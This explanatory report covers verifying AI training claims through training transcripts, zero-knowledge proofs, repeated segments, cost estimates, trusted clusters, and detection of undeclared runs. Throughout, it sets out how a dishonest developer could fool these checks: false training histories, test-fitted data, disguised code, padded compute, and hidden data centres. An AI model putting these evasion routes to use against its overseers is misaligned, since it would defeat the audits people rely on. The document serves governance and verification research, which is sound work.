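The method works best when the Prover greatly understates how much data it used. If the Prover trained on ten times as much data as it declared, nine-tenths of the steps would use undeclared data, and two random checks would detect this 99% of the time. If it used only 10% more than it declared, the auditor would need 49 checks for the same 99% detection rate.

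Nobody has built the whole system. The plan requires training to be exactly repeatable, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much this slows it down. For a Llama model with 7 billion weights trained on eight GPUs, the slowdown was 1.6% to 8.2%, and it was largest for the longest texts. When GPUs in the same server split up individual matrix multiplications, as they often do for large models, the existing repeatable settings cut communication speed by at least 64%. The plan requires new software to avoid this.

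The figures for larger models are estimates. Training a model with 405 billion weights would cost 2% to 10% more, and 1,024 GPUs would need about seven hours to prove one full step. The paper estimates that a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months, but lists 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet made a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. If there is a fundamental obstacle to doing so, the system would have to be redesigned. The claim in the paper's title that this is "possible" therefore rests on a design argument that no experiment has confirmed.

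Exact checking would also have to deal with hardware faults. Chips sometimes give a wrong result without any warning, and large data centres see roughly one of these silent errors for every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run of 10 million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 of them. If the auditor rejects every mismatch, some honest Provers will fail, but if it excuses mismatches as faults, a dishonest Prover can blame faults for the mismatches its cheating caused.

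### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof of every step has a limitation. In the one-weight model from earlier, each step moves the weight halfway towards the next number in the data. Suppose the Prover starts with a weight of 0, secretly trains on 4 and then 8, and ends at 5. A rule forbids training on 8, so the Prover wants to prove a different history for the weight 5.

| What the Prover had to fix before the secret training | A false history that it can prove afterwards |
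|---|---|
| Nothing | The weight started at 5, and no training has happened |
| The starting weight, 0 | Training on 6 and 7 took it from 0 to 3 to 5 |
| The data, 1 and 3 | It started at 13, and training took it to 7 and then 5 |
| Both the starting weight, 0, and the data, 1 and 3 | None, because training on these data takes it from 0 to 0.5 to 1.75 |

The arithmetic is correct in each of the first three histories, so the Prover could make a valid zero-knowledge proof of any of them. Stronger cryptography wouldn't help, because the proof, like a complete rerun, can't show whether the Prover actually used the claimed starting point and data.

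Finding alternative data or working backwards to a suitable starting point is much harder for a large neural network than in this example. Presenting a trained model as the starting point is still easy, so the Verifier must also check where the starting weights came from.

Neither of the two 2026 systems solves this by itself. Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting weights, because they want developers to be able to fine-tune existing models. The plan of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues fixes the starting weights before the recorded training, but doesn't yet prove that they were random. They leave that proof for a later version, which would need exact public rules for generating and rounding the numbers. A Verifier who can see the starting weights could instead regenerate them from the seed.

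It's also hard to show that the Prover fixed the data early enough. A dated hash of the dataset doesn't rule out earlier secret training. With Training Witnesses, the recorder hashes each batch just before the trainer uses it, when the trainer already knows the current weights. Choi and colleagues' rule of deriving the seed from the dataset is better because it doesn't depend on dates.

### When the Prover has to commit

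*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar timing problem in systems that certify a hidden model. In these systems, the Prover uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that its model is accurate or fair on an auditor's test data. The problem can arise if the Prover sees the test data before it commits to the model.

One example is an insurer that saves money by denying claims. If it knows the test data, it can choose training data that make the model accurate on the test and inaccurate elsewhere. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the auditor's data and less than 30% on new data of the same kind. The proof was valid, and a second proof that the insurer had trained the model correctly would have been valid too. The insurer had cheated only in its choice of data, which neither proof covered.

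Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes. Three were vulnerable, and three more would be if the auditor used public test data, as their papers suggest the auditor could. The other three resisted the attack.

The remedy is to make the Prover commit to the model before the auditor draws the test data. The auditor can then work out how far to trust the result. With n test examples, the chance that the measured error rate is wrong by more than δ is at most

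2 × e^(−2nδ²)

For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.0007. If the rule allows an error rate of 5%, the auditor could accept any model with a measured error rate of 7% or less. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less would then almost always pass, and one with a true error rate above 9% would almost always fail. Liang and colleagues use the same order in zkLLMPoT, where the auditor chooses the test texts only after the Prover has committed to the weights.

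This remedy doesn't extend to proofs of training, because there the Prover supplies the data. Luck and colleagues give the example of Confidential-DPproof, which proves that a developer used a training method that limits how much the model can reveal about any one record. If the developer puts several copies of someone's record into the dataset, the proof is still valid but that person gets much less protection.

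Fixing the data before training starts wouldn't prevent this either. It stops a Prover from fitting the data to weights it already has, but the Prover can still train on strange data and report them accurately. The transcript is then true, and a Verifier who can read the data may notice something odd. A Verifier who has only a zero-knowledge proof learns only the answers to the questions it asks. Simple statistical questions may not be enough, because Luck and colleagues constructed training data that passed standard tests for whether they came from the same source as the auditor's data.

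Most of their experiments used decision trees, with only preliminary tests on neural networks, so the results don't show how easily a developer could do this with a large language model. For personal records, they suggest that each person sign their own record, and the developer could then prove that no signature appears twice. They leave an efficient version to future work, and the approach would be hard to apply to web text, which rarely comes with a signature.

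## What would a full check cost, and which training runs does it fit?

Nobody can yet prove every step of a large training run cryptographically, so a Verifier would have to combine training rules, statistical tests and repeated segments of the run. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues sketch a single protocol that does this.

### The checks in order

The Prover hands over the data, settings and checkpoints along with the model. The Verifier then does the following.

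1. It confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question.
2. It hashes the dataset to get the seed. From the seed it works out the training order and which data the Prover had to hold out for validation.
3. It regenerates the starting weights from the seed. If they don't match the first checkpoint, it rejects the transcript.
4. It tests every segment without training anything. Using about 1% of the segment's data, it tests whether the model trained in the right order and estimates how much declared data could be missing. It also looks for a jump in the validation loss, and for weights that moved much further than in nearby segments. Segments with suspicious results go on a list.
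5. It adds some randomly chosen segments to the list.
6. It repeats the training for every segment on the list and compares the results with the reported checkpoints.

The first three steps take almost no computing, so a crude spoof fails before the Verifier has used much. If a transcript fails the order test, the Verifier first takes a larger sample, then investigates or rejects the transcript. Choi and colleagues leave open how strange a segment must look to go on the list of segments to repeat. A strict threshold would put many honest segments on the list, and the Verifier would have to repeat them all.

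The table matches each kind of false claim with the rule or test that addresses it.

| False claim | Rule or test | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model was the random start | Starting weights must come from a short seed | A model built on another model, if that model has no transcript |
| Other data, trained on honestly, led to this model | The seed depends on all the data | Data written during training; there is also no proof that a second history is infeasible |
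| Two runs were one run | Distance between checkpoints; memorisation of older data | A join combined with other tricks |
| Invented checkpoints came from training | Memorisation tests | Invented checkpoints with some real training added, which nobody has tested |
| The declared data were the only data | Distance between checkpoints; repeated segments | Modest additions to a few segments |
| The model trained on all the declared data | Limit on missing data; repeated segments | A few percent of the data |
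| Nobody edited the weights directly | Repeated segments, compared precisely | Small edits in segments that the Verifier doesn't repeat |
| The settings were as stated | Repeated segments | A learning rate secretly lowered to disguise large changes |
| The training program is an ordinary one | Approved code with a fixed structure | Cleverly disguised code |
| The Prover trained no other models | None | Any separate run |

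Baker and colleagues suggest further tests for some of these gaps. For example, nobody has ruled out that data could exist that would steer a model to a chosen checkpoint from any starting point. Such data would probably have to push the weights in the same direction repeatedly, so a Verifier could check whether an unusual number of gradients are similar. It could also check whether the model improves with more training at about the rate published trends predict, although those trends are imprecise.

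One proposed defense against disguised code is to split the training program into three parts, which compute the loss, compute the gradient, and update the weights. The Verifier connects the parts and keeps each one isolated, so the part that updates the weights receives gradients but has no access to the data. The Verifier can also replace the gradient calculation with its own version. A program that secretly loads prepared weights would then have to do so through steps that look like ordinary training. The part that computes the loss remains the least constrained, so the Verifier can concentrate on inspecting it.

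### How much computing it takes

As a share of the computing used for training, the check costs

4α/3 + Q/m

Here α is the share of the data that the Verifier tests, Q is the number of segments it repeats, and m is the number of segments in the run. The 4 is there because the Verifier measures the loss on the segment's own data at two checkpoints, and on two comparison samples. Measuring the loss takes about a third as much computing as training on the same data, so the total is divided by 3. (Hashing adds a little, but not enough to matter.)

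With α = 0.01, the first term is 0.04 ÷ 3, or about 1.3%. Choi and colleagues publish this figure, which leaves out the repeated training. Their GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so repeating two of them adds 2/18, or 11%, and brings the total to about 12.4%. Checking an honest Prover's transcript would also require this extra computation, because the protocol always repeats some segments at random. If only one segment were false, two chosen at random would still include it only 11% of the time.

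A check takes a smaller share of the training compute for a large model with more checkpoints. A training run of 10^26 FLOP for a model with a trillion weights uses about 17 trillion tokens, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. If the Prover saves 1,000 checkpoints, repeating 59 segments takes 5.9% of the training compute. This gives a 95% chance of catching a transcript that is 5% false.

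The statistical tests could take almost no compute at this scale. A 1% sample of one GPT-2 segment was about 5 million tokens. Each segment here has 17 billion tokens, so if 5 million were still enough, the tests would take only 0.04% as much compute as training. The traces may be fainter in a model trained on so much data, but a sample ten times larger would still take only 0.4%.

Even a small percentage of a frontier run takes a lot of computing. If a chip performs 10^15 operations per second and training uses 40% of that, the run takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million. Repeating 59 segments would cost about $8 million and occupy 5,700 chips for a month. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, and the history of arms control suggests that very strict verification can make states less willing to comply.

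### How much storage it takes

With Adam, a common training method, the Prover has to save each weight and two running averages of its gradients. At four bytes each, these three numbers take 12 bytes per weight, so a checkpoint of the trillion-weight model takes 12 terabytes and 1,000 checkpoints take 12,000 terabytes. The training data add only about 70 terabytes, at four bytes per token.

Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 price of $90 for a 2-terabyte drive. At that price, the drives would cost about $540,000, or 0.4% of the cost of training. Servers, backups and the time spent writing the files would add to that cost.

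Storing more checkpoints reduces how much training has to be repeated. With 10,000 checkpoints, the drives would cost $5.4 million, but repeating 59 segments would take only 0.6% of the training compute and save about $7 million. Shorter segments also accumulate less hardware noise, which makes cheating harder to hide. But the Prover pays for the drives, while the Verifier may get the savings on computing, so they would have to agree on how to share the cost.

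### Keeping the data and weights secret

Choi and colleagues assume that the Prover can safely show everything to the Verifier. Few developers would agree to this, and no rival state would. In Shavit's scheme, the Verifier sees only hashes at first and uses them to choose which checkpoints and data to test. The Prover may also have to reveal the distances between checkpoints so that the Verifier can look for unusual ones.

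The full records go only to the cluster that both sides trust. It is air-gapped, with no connection to the outside world, and keeps nothing after the check. The Verifier brings the hashes and the Prover brings the files. The cluster confirms that they match, runs the tests and reports only whether the transcript passed. It can then also check whether the rules were followed, for example by searching the data for forbidden material or measuring the model's abilities.

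If a check returns only "failed", the Verifier learns very little about what went wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier respond in stages, first asking for an explanation, then repeating more segments, then asking the cluster for more detailed results. Each stage reveals more of the Prover's secrets, which gives an honest Prover a reason to keep careful records.

The trusted cluster needs hardware that can closely reproduce the original training. (The statistical tests are less demanding, because they only average the model's losses.) Shavit suggests a separate cluster for each type of chip, which could be very expensive, or impossible if the Prover designs its own chips and is the only source of them. Choi and colleagues propose that the Prover could instead repeat a chosen segment on its own chips and save checkpoints much closer together. If a segment has 1,000 steps and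 the Prover saves a checkpoint every ten, the Verifier can pick a stretch of ten steps to repeat. The Verifier still needs some suitable hardware, but does 100 times less computing than if it repeated the whole segment.

Finding hardware that both sides trust may be harder than obtaining the hardware. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that each side bring its own machines, repeat the same work and compare results. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online draft of the proposal, points out that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. In the draft, both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as splitters that copy a signal and links that carry data one way. The Prover receives a copy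 of everything the Verifier's machine sends out, so it can check that nothing secret is leaving. The machine that repeats the work never receives the result the Prover claimed, so it can't simply return that result.

The two sides wouldn't need identical chips, as long as the Prover recorded the order in which its own chips added numbers. This design exists only on paper, and the draft includes a request for readers to look for flaws in it. The target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

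*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a fine-tuning system that trains the model on ordinary chips and later repeats selected parts of the training inside a secure area of a standard processor. The paper calls training large models inside such an area impractical. The Verifier would still have to trust the processor's manufacturer.

### When the Verifier has only a fragment of the weights

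A snapshot from one chip contains only a shard of a large model. To check that shard, the trusted cluster starts from the last checkpoint before the snapshot, trains up to the point when the snapshot was taken, and compares the matching part of the result with the shard.

A dishonest Prover could try to exploit this by presenting a different model that happens to contain the same shard. Shavit argues informally that doing so would be no easier than faking a transcript for the whole model. The Prover has three options.

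- It can treat the shard as a small network and invent a training history for that. But it has no genuine history for such a network, so it is in much the same position as a thief who has only the final weights.
- It can reuse the true history of the shard and change the data. The false data would have to give the shard exactly the same inputs and gradients as the real data did, while the loss still fell in a believable way.
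- It can invent the layers around the shard but, as mentioned earlier, these would need a history of their own that fits the shard throughout.

The argument holds only if the shard includes weights from more than one layer, because false histories are easy to find for a single linear layer. Depending on how the developer divides its model among chips, a Verifier might therefore want shards from several of them. The rule about seeds also helps, because the invented layers would have to start from the weights that the declared data produce. Nobody has tested the argument by experiment, and it doesn't show that faking a whole transcript is hard.

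### How well it fits the way developers train now

The protocol fits a run that starts from random weights and goes through a fixed dataset in random order. Developers now often train a model in several stages, and some stages fit the protocol much better than others.

Many developers save their best data for the end of training. A Prover can do this and still follow the seed rule by fixing all the data in advance, declaring which data belong to which stage, and letting the seed shuffle the data within each stage. If the Prover insists on an exact order, Baker and colleagues think random ordering is feasible only to a limited extent.

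Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol because the Prover can't commit in advance to data the model hasn't written yet. Parts of the protocol still work. The reinforcement learning stage must start from the last checkpoint of the previous stage, and if the Prover keeps the model's attempts and their scores, a Verifier can repeat the weight updates. The Verifier must also regenerate some of the attempts to check that the model wrote them, and may first have to train from the nearest checkpoint.

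Baker and colleagues think exact regeneration is feasible if the Prover records its random seeds and batches and runs the model in whole-number arithmetic. The Prover would have to generate its attempts this way from the beginning. Even then, the Verifier would lose the protection against a second history for the entire reinforcement learning stage. If that stage took half the compute, the protection would cover only the other half.

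**Synthetic data.** Text written by another model before training starts is fixed data like any other, so the protocol needs no changes. It is harder to judge whether the text is harmless. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for the program that generated it, or comparing the text's word statistics with those of ordinary text. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could use AI-text detectors to enforce a limit on synthetic data. It concedes that such a limit would be hard to define, and mentions restricting the amount of synthetic data, its subjects or the models that may write it.

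**Distillation.** A student model that trains on its teacher's finished texts also fits the protocol. But students often learn from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. With 50,000 possible tokens and two bytes per probability, storing these for a trillion tokens of training would take 100,000 terabytes. The Prover would have to keep only the highest probabilities, or give the Verifier access to the teacher to recalculate all of them. In both cases the transcript leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so a rule about total compute would need a transcript for the teacher too.

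Some developers merge several models by averaging their weights. No training steps lead from the original models to the merged one, so in an ordinary transcript an honest merge would look like a spoof. If the Prover declares the merge, the Verifier can recalculate the average with very little computing. However, the Verifier also needs a transcript for every original model, so a merge of ten models could take ten times as much work to check as one of them.

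If training becomes unstable, a developer may go back to an earlier checkpoint, lower the learning rate and skip some batches. A Verifier can repeat the training with these changes if the Prover records them. The Verifier should also limit how many batches the Prover may skip, because otherwise the Prover could pick its data after seeing the weights. The Prover also has to keep its records of the abandoned part of the run, because a chip may have taken a snapshot during it that the Prover couldn't otherwise explain.

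Adding new data halfway through training is a bigger problem because the new seed gives a weaker guarantee from that point on, as it does when data arrive in blocks. This is true even if the developer is honest and found a better dataset.

### Runs that nobody declared

A true transcript of one training run doesn't rule out other runs. A developer could give a regulator an accurate record of a harmless model while training a forbidden one elsewhere. Shavit acknowledges this problem for companies that might voluntarily publish hashed transcripts. Like nuclear inspectors, Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. Testing a transcript helps only with checking correctness.

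A verifier can look for undeclared runs by sampling chips. Suppose a Prover owns 100,000 chips and uses 4,000 of them for a year on a secret run. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip used on the run for a month has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot of it. A randomly chosen chip would therefore contain evidence of the secret run with probability 0.04 × 0.95, or about 3.8%. A verifier who inspected 60 randomly chosen chips over the year would find such evidence about 90% of the time.

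| Size of the secret run | Inspections a year if the Prover owns 100,000 chips | If it owns 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

These are Shavit's figures for a 90% chance of detection within 30 days of the end of the run, with chips as fast as NVIDIA's H100. Large runs are much easier to detect because they need more chips. The guarantee covers only runs at least twice the legal limit, since a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation. Faster chips make detection harder because a secret run needs fewer of them.

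In what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, a Verifier checks that the declared work explains nearly all the computing the chips did. Running 100,000 chips for a year gives 876 million chip-hours. The 10^26 FLOP run above needs about 70 million, or 8% of the total, so the declared work would have to explain more than 92% to rule out such a run. A Prover could try to fill the gap by declaring the same work twice or by padding its programs with useless calculations. Baker and colleagues consider the padding especially hard to detect. If the accounting works, it also makes spoofing harder, because a Prover would have little unexplained computing left to use in searching for a false history.

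Limiting data flows would make undeclared training difficult in data centres meant to serve customers. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange gradients, whereas chips answering users mostly send text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes each, its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes, which each group of chips must send and receive at every training step. With a step every ten seconds, that is about 260 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips answering users needs about 1.4 megabytes per second.

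They tried this on two machines with two chips each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while generating text, images or video stayed below 1 megabyte per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second stopped training from finishing in a reasonable time. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for loading. They also tested a training method that cuts traffic by a factor of about 100 by exchanging updates only every 500 steps, and they conclude that the limit still works against it. But a test with four chips leaves a lot of uncertainty about how the limit would work in a data centre with 100,000. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* warns that such limits might do little against reinforcement learning, because much of it consists of the model generating text.

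Other proposals examine the traffic instead of limiting it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), the Verifier hashes everything that enters or leaves a data centre, and the Prover must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a narrower proof, that a data centre's work consists of separate pieces. Answering users is work of this kind and frontier training can't be, so the Prover could show, without revealing what its chips were doing, that no frontier training took place.

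Electricity use can also reveal training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by a chip for 23.4 hours. A detector that had learned only from recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing training, even when the operator tried five ways of disguising it. But if the operator secretly trains a model during those recordings, the detector may later accept training as normal.

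All of these methods work only in data centres that the Verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues suggest relying on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find hidden ones. Large AI projects usually involve hundreds of people, and many others build, supply and maintain the buildings. Baker and colleagues propose that a Prover regularly send employees to private meetings in an office secured by the Verifier. Every meeting would last the same time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. A state that chose a few loyal people and told each of them very little might still keep its secret.
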